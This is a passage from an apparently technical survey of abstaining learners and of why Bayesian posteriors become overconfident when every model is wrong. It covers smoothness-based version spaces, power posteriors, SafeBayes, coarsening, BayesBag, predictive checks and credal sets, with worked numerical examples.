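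These results support using the index to rank inputs, but they don't test the guarantee. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is above 1 even for d = 1, so LESS itself would keep every hypothesis. The experiments do show that f*'s mistakes are often where the index is low. In one of Wiener and El-Yaniv's synthetic tests, the true boundary was a sine curve and the labels were noisy. At low coverage, the learner's error fell well below f*'s error over all inputs, which is the reverse of what happens in the interval example.

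### Version spaces based on smoothness

A learner can also replace a restrictive model class with an assumption about how fast the answer can change between nearby inputs. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) does this for a fixed pool of images, where the learner may request labels for a few. A neural network turns each image into a vector, and a final layer, the head, gives each class a score. A class's lead is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. The method assumes that between any two vectors, no class's lead changes by more than L times the distance between them, which is called a Lipschitz bound.

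Its version space contains every head that satisfies this bound and gives the correct class at least a specified lead on each labeled image. If L is 1 and the correct class leads by at least 2 on a labeled image of a cat, then "cat" still leads by at least 0.5 on any image 1.5 away. Every head in the version space classifies that image as a cat, so the learner answers "cat". At a distance of 3, another class could be ahead, and the learner abstains unless other labels make the heads agree. Unlike the KWIK learner for straight lines, this one abstains more often far from its data.

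If L is too small, the learner answers too often. If the correct value in the same example is 2, another class could lead by as much as 1 at a distance of 1.5, so the image might be a dog. The single label justifies answers only within a distance of 1, but the learner answers up to a distance of 2. An L that is too large causes unnecessary abstentions but no wrong answers.

Labels can sometimes show that L is too small, but no set of labels can show that it is large enough for the unlabeled images. For example, if a cat image and a dog image are 1 apart and each has a lead of 2, the dog class's lead must rise from −2 or less at the cat image to 2 or more at the dog image, so L must be at least 4.

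In Khosravani's method, L and the required leads come from the learner's trained head, so the version space is guaranteed to contain that head, but not one that classifies every image correctly. If the network places a dog very close to several labeled cats, every head in the version space may classify it as a cat, even though L is a valid bound for the trained head. Khosravani says that the method certifies agreement, and that correctness requires further assumptions, such as well-separated classes in the vector space.

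In the experiments, the pools were the test images of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). The network had trained on separate images from the same collections. The table gives the largest share of each pool that the method could answer.

| Choice of images to label | CIFAR-10, 50 labels | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | SVHN, 131 labels | SVHN, 1,302 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with many unlabeled neighbors not yet covered | 80% | 85% | 78% | 61% |
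| Random images | 51% | 85% | 68% | 84% |
| Images farthest from those already chosen | 14% | 42% | 34% | 58% |

The method was competitive with standard confidence thresholds on the images it answered, and often better, but those thresholds could reach higher coverage. In the first row, coverage on SVHN falls from 78% to 61% with ten times as many labels. If L and the required leads were fixed in advance, adding labels could only shrink the version space and increase agreement. Here the learner trains a new head for each set of labels, which changes L, the leads, and therefore the assumptions behind its answers.

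## Why Bayesian posteriors become overconfident when every model is wrong

Bayes' rule assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and with enough data it usually produces near-certainty whether or not that assumption holds. This weakens the posterior's apparent advantage over a version space as a basis for abstention. The posterior shows how much support each hypothesis has, because one odd label only reduces a hypothesis's weight unless the hypothesis gave that label zero probability.

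### When a Bayesian learner abstains

A learner that estimates a number, such as the average effect of a drug, can output ⊥ while its posterior is still wide. A learner that compares a few separate models can output ⊥ until the probable ones agree.

More data tends to end both kinds of abstention. Suppose a learner estimates a mean from n measurements and assumes that they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a flat prior, its posterior has standard deviation σ/√n, even if the measurements look nothing like a normal distribution. If the learner is choosing between separate models instead, the logarithm of the odds between any two is a sum with one term per observation. That sum usually moves away from zero as n grows, even if both models are wrong.

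A Bayesian version of the KWIK learner that fitted straight lines to x² is trained on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the outputs. After n examples, its posterior for the height of the line at x = 10 has a standard deviation of about 33/√n, much larger than near the data. This improves on the original learner, which ignored distance from the data, but the uncertainty still shrinks as n grows. If the learner answers once its 95% interval extends no more than 1 in either direction, it abstains at x = 10 until it has about 4,200 examples, then answers roughly 9.8 when the true value is 100.

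### The least wrong model

The posterior usually settles on the model closest to the truth in one specific sense. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a model from the truth is the average of

ln(true probability of the observation / model's probability of the observation)

over observations from the true distribution. (For continuous data, densities replace probabilities.) It is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. The KL projection is the model in the class with the smallest divergence.

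The law of large numbers explains why the posterior moves there. If two models have divergences D₁ and D₂, the log odds in favor of the first grow by D₂ − D₁ per observation on average. Any model with a larger divergence than the projection therefore loses weight exponentially. For a fair coin, a model that gives heads probability q has divergence −½ ln(4q(1 − q)), which is 0.020 for q = 0.6 and 0.223 for q = 0.8. If those are the only two candidates, the log odds in favor of 0.6 are typically around 20 after 100 tosses, which means odds of about 500 million to one, so the learner is practically certain of a false model.

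*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) traces this result to a 1966 paper by Berk. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends it to very large model classes, under conditions on the model and the prior. Without those conditions, the posterior can fail to reach the projection.

The KL projection is the best hypothesis in the class under log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened. Like the best-in-class hypothesis f*, it can be wrong at any given input. In the x² example, it is the line x − 1/6, which gives the answer of 9.8.

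### Posterior width and actual error

Even when the KL projection has the right value for the quantity of interest, the posterior can be too narrow around it. For a model with one parameter θ, let V be the average second derivative of −ln p(y; θ) at the projection, and let J be the variance of its first derivative there. For large n,

- the posterior variance is about 1/(nV), and
- the variance of the estimate from one data set to another is about J/(nV²).

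When the model is true, J equals V, the two variances match, and a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of data sets. When the model is wrong, J and V can differ by any factor. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior is still approximately normal but conclude that its intervals are not valid confidence intervals. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the share of data sets in which such an interval contains its target can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

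For example, suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 3, but the learner's model fixes it at 1. Here V = 1 and J = 9, so the estimate's standard deviation is three times the posterior's. The learner's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of the sample mean, which is 0.65 of the estimate's real standard deviation, so it contains the true mean about 49% of the time.

More data doesn't improve coverage, because the interval's width and the typical error of its center both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The interval extends 0.196 on each side with 100 measurements and 0.0196 with 10,000, but it misses the true mean in about half of all data sets either way. A learner that abstains until its interval is narrow enough will eventually answer, still with 49% coverage.

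This learner could avoid the problem by estimating the standard deviation from the data. Other errors in the model are harder to fix. Suppose the measurements do have a standard deviation of 1, but a database has stored each of them nine times, and the model treats all the records as independent. The standard deviation of the estimate is again three times that of the posterior, so coverage is again 49%. Estimating the measurements' standard deviation makes no difference here because the copies have the same spread as the originals.

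A wrong model can also make the posterior too wide. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the model fixes it at 3, the interval almost always contains the true mean, and the learner abstains longer than it has to. The learner can't tell from the width of its posterior whether it is too wide or too narrow.

### A fair coin and two biased models

With separate models, the errors can be much larger. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a learner that considers two models of a coin, one with a 0.2 probability of heads and the other with 0.8. The coin is fair, so both models are equally wrong.

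Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. If the learner starts with even odds, the log odds are therefore

(heads − tails) × ln 4.

After n tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √n. A difference of 10 is therefore common after 100 tosses, and it gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The odds are at least that extreme in 37% of data sets of 100 tosses.

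Suppose the learner abstains unless one model has a posterior probability above 99%. It answers as soon as the numbers of heads and tails differ by 4, which gives odds of 256 to 1. The table shows how often it answers.

| Tosses | Odds when heads and tails differ by √n | Data sets in which the learner answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 80 to 1 | 34% |
| 100 | about 1 million to 1 | 76% |
| 1,000 | about 10¹⁹ to 1 | 92% |
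| 10,000 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 98% |

Half of these answers are for 0.2 and half for 0.8. The data contain no evidence for either model over the other, but the learner abstains less as it collects more data.

If one of the two models were true, a 99% threshold would be safe. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.8. Each flip then multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong model by 1/4 with probability 0.8 and by 4 with probability 0.2. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, so the average odds stay at 1 however long the run is. A positive quantity with an average of 1 has at most a 1/99 chance of reaching 99, so the learner has at most about a 1% chance of giving the wrong model 99% of the posterior.

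This proof uses realizability when it averages over tosses drawn from one of the learner's own models. For a fair coin, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.125 instead of 1, so the 1% limit no longer follows.

In this example, a larger model class solves the problem. If the learner considers every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, its posterior settles around 0.5. Grünwald and van Ommen warn that filling the gaps between models this way is not enough for regression with many inputs.

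### Evolutionary trees

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause similar problems. Biologists often use Bayesian methods to work out how species are related, and the posterior probabilities they get are suspiciously high. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) reports that the first such calculation gave a tree for five species of great apes a posterior probability of 0.9999, using only 739 positions in their DNA. Different models of evolution can also give near-certain support to conflicting trees from the same data.

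Yang and Zhu illustrate this with a fair coin and two equally wrong models, which put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. One model or the other has a posterior above 99% in about 73% of data sets after 1,000 tosses, and in about 99% after a million. Yang and Zhu then improve the first model slightly by changing 0.4 to 0.42. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model, 0.6, still has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. Its posterior exceeds 99% in more than 1% of data sets at every run length from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

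It takes so long because the log odds move in favor of 0.42 by an average of only 0.0074 per toss, while their standard deviation is about 0.36√n. After 1,000 tosses, the average is 7.4 and the standard deviation is 11.5, so chance can easily produce large odds against 0.42. The average exceeds the standard deviation only after about 2,400 tosses, and a learner with a 99% threshold starts answering long before then.

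In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated DNA sequences for four species, with some positions evolving faster than others. They then analyzed the sequences with a model in which all positions evolve at the same rate. This made all three possible trees wrong as statistical models, although the true tree was slightly less wrong than the other two. At first, longer sequences made the results worse:

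| DNA positions | True tree has a posterior below 1% | A wrong tree has a posterior above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of data sets | 3.8% of data sets |
| 10,000 | 25.0% of data sets | 16.6% of data sets |

The true tree wins eventually, but the range in which wrong trees too often get strong support extends beyond 100,000 positions.

Other biologists have blamed the high probabilities on dependence between DNA positions, which would make the data less informative than the model assumes, as with the copied records. Yang and Zhu object that dependence should be stronger within genes than in the DNA between them, yet the DNA between genes gives the more extreme posteriors. Dependence may still contribute, but their simulation shows that it isn't necessary, because the simulated positions evolved independently.

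Ties between correct models are much less harmful. Yang and Zhu compare two models of a balance, one with an unknown negative bias and one with an unknown positive bias. The balance is actually unbiased, and both models can get arbitrarily close to the truth if the bias is small enough. The posterior probability of either model is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across large data sets, so one of them exceeds 99% in only 2% of data sets. Even then, the estimated bias is close to zero under both models, so it matters little which one the learner picks.

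### Economic models and brain scans

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reports the same instability in two well-known applications. One application compared nine versions of a standard model of the economy and gave one version a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of the original data to create 1,000 artificial data sets and repeated the comparison on each. Some version had a posterior probability above 0.99 in 35% of these data sets, but the winner varied among five versions.

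Their other example used brain scans of 25 people to determine which of three brain regions receives the signal when a person hears speech. The posterior probability of one region was 1.00 after rounding. In a noticeable share of resampled data sets, the evidence was just as conclusive for a different region. A learner that abstains below 95% confidence would have answered in both examples, although a somewhat different sample could have led it to contradict that answer with equal confidence.

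For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues derive how much the log odds vary between data sets. If both models assume noise with variance σ² and the true variance is σ*², the variance of the log odds is

(σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + (σ*⁴/2σ⁴) × ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two models' best approximations to the true average outputs, and ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. The factor ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures how many free parameters the models don't share. Overconfidence is therefore likely when the models' best approximations differ greatly, when the models have many unshared parameters, or when they underestimate the noise.

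For example, suppose the approximations differ by 0.2 on each of 10,000 observations and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as both models assume. The first term is 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, so the log odds have a standard deviation of at least 20. Odds of e²⁰, about 485 million to one, are then typical, even if the two models are equally far from the truth. If the noise actually has a standard deviation of 3, the log odds vary at least three times as much.

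An abstaining learner needs models that can disagree, but the formula shows that comparing a few very different models makes the posterior more likely to concentrate on one of them, almost at random, and give the others practically no weight. The models' disagreement then no longer makes the learner abstain.

### A posterior that never finds the best classifier

In all these cases, the posterior concentrates on the best available model if that model is strictly better than the others and there are enough data. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove that this can fail when the model class is infinite. In their construction, the learner can keep choosing bad classifiers forever, even though the class contains a much better one with a large prior probability.

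Each classifier uses one binary feature of the input as its prediction. One good classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs. There are infinitely many others, whose features are always right on, say, 30% of inputs and are independent coin flips on the other 70%, which are hard, so each of these classifiers is wrong on 35% of inputs.

To apply Bayes' rule, the learner has to turn the classifiers into probability models. A common way to do this is to assume that each classifier has an unknown error rate that is the same for all inputs. This assumption makes the model wrong. On an easy input, all the other features match the label, so the label is certain, but the model still gives the good classifier a 20% chance of error.

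After m examples, the comparison goes as follows.

1. About 0.7m of the examples are hard. Any one of the bad classifiers gets them all right by luck with probability 2^(−0.7m).
2. Among the first 2^(0.7m) or so bad classifiers, at least one is therefore likely to fit the whole sample perfectly.
3. The prior gives the k-th classifier a weight of roughly 1/k, so the lucky one starts with a weight of about 2^(−0.7m). It then loses almost nothing, since it predicts every label correctly.
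4. The good classifier starts with a large weight, but it makes errors on 20% of the labels. Even with its error rate set to 20%, it gives the labels a probability of only about 2^(−0.72m).

The posterior favors the lucky classifier by a factor of about 2^(0.02m), where m is the number of examples. After 100,000 examples, the factor is around 2²⁰⁰⁰. This classifier is wrong on 35% of new examples, so it soon stops fitting the data, but there is always another classifier further down the list that has fitted every example so far.

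If the learner uses only its most probable classifier, it has no basis for abstaining. Starting from a flat prior on the error rate, after 100,000 examples without an error it estimates that this classifier is wrong on about one in 100,000 inputs.

Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate also stays near the higher value for a learner that averages over the whole posterior but always has to answer. A learner that may abstain could do better. The posterior is typically spread over many lucky classifiers, which tend to split about evenly on a hard input, so the learner could detect their disagreement and abstain. The theorem is therefore more damaging for learners that keep one model than for those that keep many.

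The construction requires infinitely many classifiers with independent features, because with a finite class the posterior would eventually concentrate on the good one. The prior must also decrease slowly. If it decreases faster, the proof still works, but only when the good classifier's error rate is lower, and the possible gap between good and bad classifiers is smaller.

### Regression spoiled by easy data

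Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. In their main experiment, the output depends on four inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and the learner can use up to 50 inputs. It averages over models with different numbers of inputs, with a prior that favors smaller models. In every model, the noise has the same variance everywhere.

The experiment has two versions:

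- In the version where the model is correct, the noise always has a variance of 1/40.
- In the version where the model is wrong, a coin flip decides the kind of each example. Half the examples have noise with a variance of 1/20. In the other half, all inputs and the output are exactly zero.

In both versions, the learner's class contains the true coefficients and the noise has the same average variance. The examples at zero even lie exactly on the function the learner should find.

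Bayesian inference did very well when the model was correct, but when it was wrong, the posterior favored models with far too many inputs. Over the first 100 examples, the squared error of the predictions averaged about three times that of the best model in the class. The predictions were also overconfident, with actual errors larger than the posterior implied. Recovery took much longer with up to 100 inputs than with up to 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many inputs the learner might never recover, but the experiments can't prove this.

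The failure comes from mixing models. Complex models can make the mixture's predictions very precise at zero, where half of the data lie, so its log loss there is very low. Elsewhere, the same models predict the wrong averages, but this increases log loss by less than the precision at zero reduces it. The mixture therefore has a lower log loss than any single model in the class, including the one with the true coefficients, but a much higher squared error.

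After about 90 examples, the mixture was ahead of the best single model by more than 30 units of log loss. If the data came from a model drawn from the learner's prior, the mixture would have at most an e⁻³⁰ chance, about one in ten trillion, of getting that far ahead of that model. So the data can conflict sharply with the learner's assumptions as a whole. The posterior doesn't show this conflict, because its weights always sum to 1 and only compare the models with each other.

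Grünwald and van Ommen say they chose this example to produce a failure, and they don't know how often such failures occur with real data. The effects were smaller but still present when the easy examples were close to zero instead of exactly zero. Several standard alternatives, including cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data. Giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule worked much better, and it is one of several changes that can make a posterior more cautious.

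### Was Bayesian inference meant for this?

One objection to these results is that Bayesian inference was not designed for cases where every model is wrong. On this view, if the truth is left out of the comparison, the mistake is the user's and the remedy is a better model. Yang and Zhu call a version of this view legitimate, but add that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method of inference.

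Grünwald and Langford reply that people use Bayesian methods with wrong models all the time, and often have no choice. They may know that noise depends on the input without knowing how, and no practical prior could cover every possibility. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that users should check their models and replace bad ones, but point out that many successful applications, such as spam filters and data compression, use models that are obviously wrong but contain a good predictor. Users can reasonably expect the learner to find that predictor.

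Jewson reviews another defense of the posterior that does not require a true model. The posterior is also the distribution that best balances low average log loss on the data against closeness to the prior, measured by KL divergence. It is therefore a reasonable compromise for a user who accepts those two criteria. But an abstaining learner needs answers given a posterior probability of 99% to be right 99% of the time, and this defense does not guarantee that.

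### A limit on total loss

Bayesian prediction does keep one strong guarantee without realizability. The learner's probability for a whole sequence of labels is the average of its hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the prior. It is therefore at least as large as any one term, which is the prior weight π(h) of a hypothesis h times the probability that h gave to the labels. Taking minus the logarithm gives

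learner's total log loss ≤ total log loss of h + ln(1/π(h)).

This holds for every hypothesis and every sequence of labels, however the labels are generated. With 1,000 hypotheses of equal weight, the learner's total loss is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 more than that of the best hypothesis, even over a million predictions.

If realizability holds and the labels have no noise, this also limits confident mistakes. The true hypothesis then has zero total loss, so the learner's total loss is at most 6.9. Each time the learner assigns a probability of 99% or more to a wrong answer, it loses at least ln 100 ≈ 4.6. It can therefore make at most one such mistake, however long the run is.

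Under misspecification, the total loss of the best hypothesis can grow with the number of predictions, and the bound on confident wrong answers grows with it. If the best hypothesis loses 0.1 per prediction on average, its total loss after a million predictions is 100,000. The bound then allows about 21,700 wrong answers with a stated confidence of 99% or more. The bound also doesn't limit where these errors occur, so they could all be on the same rare kind of input.

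In the coin example, the learner's total loss never exceeds that of the better of its two models by more than ln 2. But a forecaster who said 50% every time would average 0.22 less loss per toss than either model. The learner can satisfy the bound and still be practically certain that heads has a probability of 0.8.

For other measures of error, the guarantee is weaker still. Grünwald and Langford use it to limit the share of wrong classifications. If the best classifier's error rate is μ, the learner's long-run average error rate is at most about

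−μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ).

This is 8% when the best classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, but 72%, worse than guessing, when it is wrong on 20%. The regression experiment shows that predictions can be poor by squared error even when the total log loss is low.

The bound also covers only predictions whose labels the learner later uses to update its posterior. A KWIK learner sees labels only when it abstains, so the bound limits its loss on the predictions it withheld but not its errors in the answers it gave.

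## Changes to Bayesian inference that restore some caution

Bayes' rule treats every observation as an exact draw from one of the learner's models, which is why a posterior can become certain of a false one. Jewson surveys methods that relax this assumption. Most of them make a learner abstain for longer, but if this caution fades as data accumulate, they only postpone the wrong answers.

### Giving the data less weight

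The simplest change raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ.

Statisticians form a tempered posterior, or power posterior, by raising the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate, and combining it with the prior. Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With n observations, the tempered posterior is about as wide as an ordinary posterior based on only wn observations.

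This can correct an interval that is too narrow. In the earlier example, the measurements had a standard deviation of 3, the model assumed 1, and the 95% interval contained the true mean in only 49% of data sets. With w = 1/9, the interval is three times as wide and contains the true mean in 95% of data sets.

Tempering doesn't improve forecasts of the next measurement in the same way. The model still assumes a standard deviation of 1, so with plenty of data and any fixed w, its 95% forecast interval extends about 2 on each side and contains the next measurement only 49% of the time. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that once the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting model, tempering has almost no effect on predictions. It therefore can't correct that model's miscalibration, though it can still help in small samples.

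When the learner compares separate models, the power multiplies the log odds by w. In the fair coin example, with the models 0.2 and 0.8 and a 99% threshold for answering, setting w = 0.1 means that heads and tails have to differ by 34 instead of 4. The difference between heads and tails grows like √n by chance, so any fixed power only delays the unjustified answers.

### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes to choose the power from the data. In their regression experiment, the posterior favored mixtures with a low log loss even though the individual models predicted badly. SafeBayes therefore scores the individual models rather than their mixture. For each candidate power, it goes through the examples in order, forms the tempered posterior from the earlier examples, and computes the average log loss of the individual models under that posterior on the next example.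 It picks the power with the lowest total loss.

In one version of the experiment, the true function was zero everywhere, about half of the 100 examples lay exactly at the origin, and the learner could use polynomials up to degree 50. Ordinary Bayes overfitted, while SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Across the experiments, SafeBayes had a much lower squared error than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong, and was hardly worse when the model was right. Choosing the power by Bayesian methods gave the data far too much weight.

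SafeBayes does not help with the fair coin. Both models have the same expected loss on every toss, so every power has the same expected total loss, and chance determines which power SafeBayes selects.

### Published coverage for four ways to choose the power

Wu and Martin tested SafeBayes against three other methods in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*:

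- Holmes and Walker match the expected information gain to what it would be if the model were true.
- Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on randomly reweighted data.
- Syring and Martin resample the data many times and adjust the power until 95% of the resulting intervals contain the original estimate.

The table shows how often nominal 95% regions contained their target in the most severely misspecified versions of two problems. One is a linear regression whose noise depends on an input. The other is to estimate how much a patient's condition must improve before the patient is more likely than not to call a treatment effective, using a logistic curve when the true curve has another shape.

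| Method | Regression, 100 examples | Regression, 400 examples | Wrong curve, 100 examples | Wrong curve, 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

Under mild misspecification, the methods differed much less. In the regression, the models were centered on the right coefficients and only their width was wrong, so a well-chosen power could correct it. With the wrong curve, the estimate was off by about 0.5, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 on each side at 400 examples, and more data narrowed them around the wrong value.

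Wu and Martin solved this problem by using a different loss function. They replaced the likelihood with the share of patients that a threshold misclassifies, which gives a Gibbs posterior that estimates the threshold directly, without fitting a curve. Coverage at 400 examples rose to 96% with Syring and Martin's method, though the intervals became almost three times as long. It rose only to 62% with SafeBayes.

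A learner therefore needs both the right target and a good power. Syring and Martin's method had no formal proof when Wu and Martin tested it. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, still describe how to choose the power, and what guarantees the resulting posterior has, as open questions. They prove conditions under which the posterior mean is approximately normally distributed in large samples, even if the power depends arbitrarily on the data.

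### Treating the data as approximate

Ordinary Bayes conditions on having observed exactly these data. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, condition instead on the model producing data close to them. They measure closeness by KL divergence and give the allowed distance an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The resulting coarsened posterior is approximately a power posterior with

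w = 1/(1 + n/α).

This power shrinks as n grows, so the data never count for more than α observations. The table shows how often the learner with the two coin models answers even though the coin is fair.

| Tosses | Ordinary posterior | Fixed power of 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| 100 | 76% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 30% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 74% | 0.1% |

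Miller and Dunson use a similar example to show how to choose α. An experimenter gives a 50% prior to a coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest over all other probabilities of heads. Recording errors may shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which suggests α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If 51% of 100,000 tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior for a fair coin is below one in a million, but the coarsened one is about 96%. If 56% are heads, the coarsened posterior drops below 1%, so the method still detects a bias well above the tolerance.

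An abstaining learner can rely on this only if it knows roughly how wrong its models are, just as the tolerant KWIK learner had to know D. Suppose the coin is fair and the models are 0.6 and 0.8. With α = 100, the odds for 0.6 level off at about 600 million to one, and the learner is certain of a false model. With α = 10, they level off at about 8 to one, and it abstains permanently. If the tolerance is too high, however, the posterior stays vague even when the model is nearly right.

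### Matching the posterior's width to sampling error

One learning rate can't usually correct every parameter, because the same misspecification may make one interval too narrow and another too wide. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, replace the likelihood with a function of the score, which is the derivative of the log-likelihood. For one parameter θ, the replacement is roughly

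exp(−S(θ)²/(2nJ)),

where S(θ) is the total score and J is the variance of the score per observation, estimated from the data. Near the best-fitting value θ̂, the score is about −nV(θ − θ̂), with V as in the previous section. Substituting this gives a normal distribution with variance J/(nV²), which is the true sampling variance of the estimate. With several parameters, a matrix replaces J and corrects each width separately.

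Frazier and colleagues tested this on regressions with 100 examples and noise that grew with one input. The ordinary 95% interval for that input's coefficient contained the true value in 69% of data sets, while the interval from their version did so in close to 95%.

BayesBag reaches a similar result by resampling. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw many data sets at random from the original one, with replacement, compute an ordinary posterior for each, and average them. If the resampled data sets are as large as the original, the variance is about

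1/(nV) + J/(nV²),

the ordinary posterior variance plus the sampling variance. BayesBag is therefore never overconfident about the KL projection in large samples, under standard conditions. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 1, its coverage is 96%. If the model is correct, the variance is twice what it should be, so the learner abstains longer than necessary.

Huggins and Miller justify BayesBag without reference to a true parameter. If two independent data sets each give a valid 95% interval, the intervals must overlap with probability at least 0.95² ≈ 90%. When measurements have a standard deviation of 5 and the model assumes 1, ordinary Bayesian intervals overlap only 42% of the time. BayesBag meets the requirement, but Huggins and Miller point out that a method that always gives the same interval would also meet it, even if that interval were wrong.

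BayesBag also helps with the two coin models. When the resampled data sets are as large as the original, the averaged probability of either model is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in large samples, so the learner answers in about 2% of data sets instead of nearly all. If the resampled sets are a shrinking fraction of the original as it grows, both probabilities approach 50%. Huggins and Miller recommend such smaller sets for choosing between models in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020). But if one false model is strictly better than the other, BayesBag's probability for the better model eventually approaches 100%.

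Both methods estimate sampling error from the data, so using them correctly requires knowing which observations are independent. For the database that stored every measurement nine times, the score method still has 49% coverage, and BayesBag has only about 64%.

### Weighting models by how well they predict together

The ordinary posterior balances the average log loss of its individual models against closeness to the prior. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) replace that average with the log loss of the mixture of models. Their posterior still concentrates on one model if that model is right, but otherwise it can stay spread out permanently.

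For the fair coin, the best mixture gives half the weight to each model and predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is correct. The learner never becomes certain of either model, however many tosses it sees. McLatchie and colleagues argue that scientists treat uncertainty this way. Measurements of the universe's expansion conflict with the standard cosmological model, and more of the same measurements would not make cosmologists surer of its parameters.

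The posterior stays spread over several models only if mixing them improves the predictions. If a coin lands heads 95% of the time and the two models give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8, no mixture predicts better than the 0.8 model alone, so the posterior concentrates on that model even though it is false. The choice of loss also matters. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, the mixture with the lower log loss had the higher squared error. Partly for this reason, McLatchie and colleagues allow other scoring rules.

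### Checking the model before trusting it

The methods above change how a learner uses its models. A learner can also test whether its models fit and abstain if they don't. A posterior predictive check simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the observations. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, object that this uses the same data to fit and judge the model, which can make the p-values unreliable. They compare the model's predictions with held-out data instead and prove that this check is properly calibrated. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) also proposes checks that split the data into training and test sets.

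A holdout check works very well for the fair coin. Suppose the first 100 tosses have made the learner almost certain that the probability of heads is 0.8. This model predicts 80 heads in the next 100 tosses, give or take 4. The coin produces about 50, so the learner can reject the model and withhold its answer.

In other cases, the user has to know what to look for. The Bayesian learner that fitted straight lines to x² started answering at x = 10 after about 4,200 examples. Suppose it fits the line to half of them and tests it on the rest. The curvature raises the average squared error by only about 0.6%, which is too little to notice, but a test for a curved pattern in the errors would typically give a result 3.4 standard deviations from zero.

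If the true function were linear up to 1 and curved only beyond it, no held-out example from the linear part could reveal the problem. Held-out records also don't reveal duplicates, because the copies have the same distribution as the originals. BayesBag's variance provides another check. With full-size resampled sets, it should be about twice the ordinary posterior's if the model is right. A ratio of 10, as in the example with standard deviations of 3 and 1, indicates misspecification.

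Simulated data can help detect or correct for a bad prior. A prior predictive check, described in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024), generates data from the prior alone so that experts can judge whether the data look plausible. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) adjusts credible regions so that their coverage is right for any prior. This guarantee assumes that the model of the data is correct, so it does not hold when the model class lacks the truth.

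### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All these methods use hypotheses that assign a probability to every possible observation. A more radical change lets a hypothesis be a set of distributions, without specifying which one is correct. The philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of distributions a credal set, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. The learner evaluates an action by its lower expectation, which is the smallest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

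In the earlier example, the drug helps only at doses from 5 to 8 mg, so every threshold rule is false. But if each hypothesis restricts the label only for doses up to 8 mg and allows either label above that, the partial hypothesis with a = 5 is true. No correct label eliminates it, so the argument from surviving candidates works again. If every surviving hypothesis allows only one label at some input, and they all allow the same one, that label is correct.

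At 9 mg, every hypothesis allows both labels, so the learner abstains. But if the drug were already toxic at 8 mg, every partial hypothesis would be false, and the learner could again recommend a toxic dose without warning.

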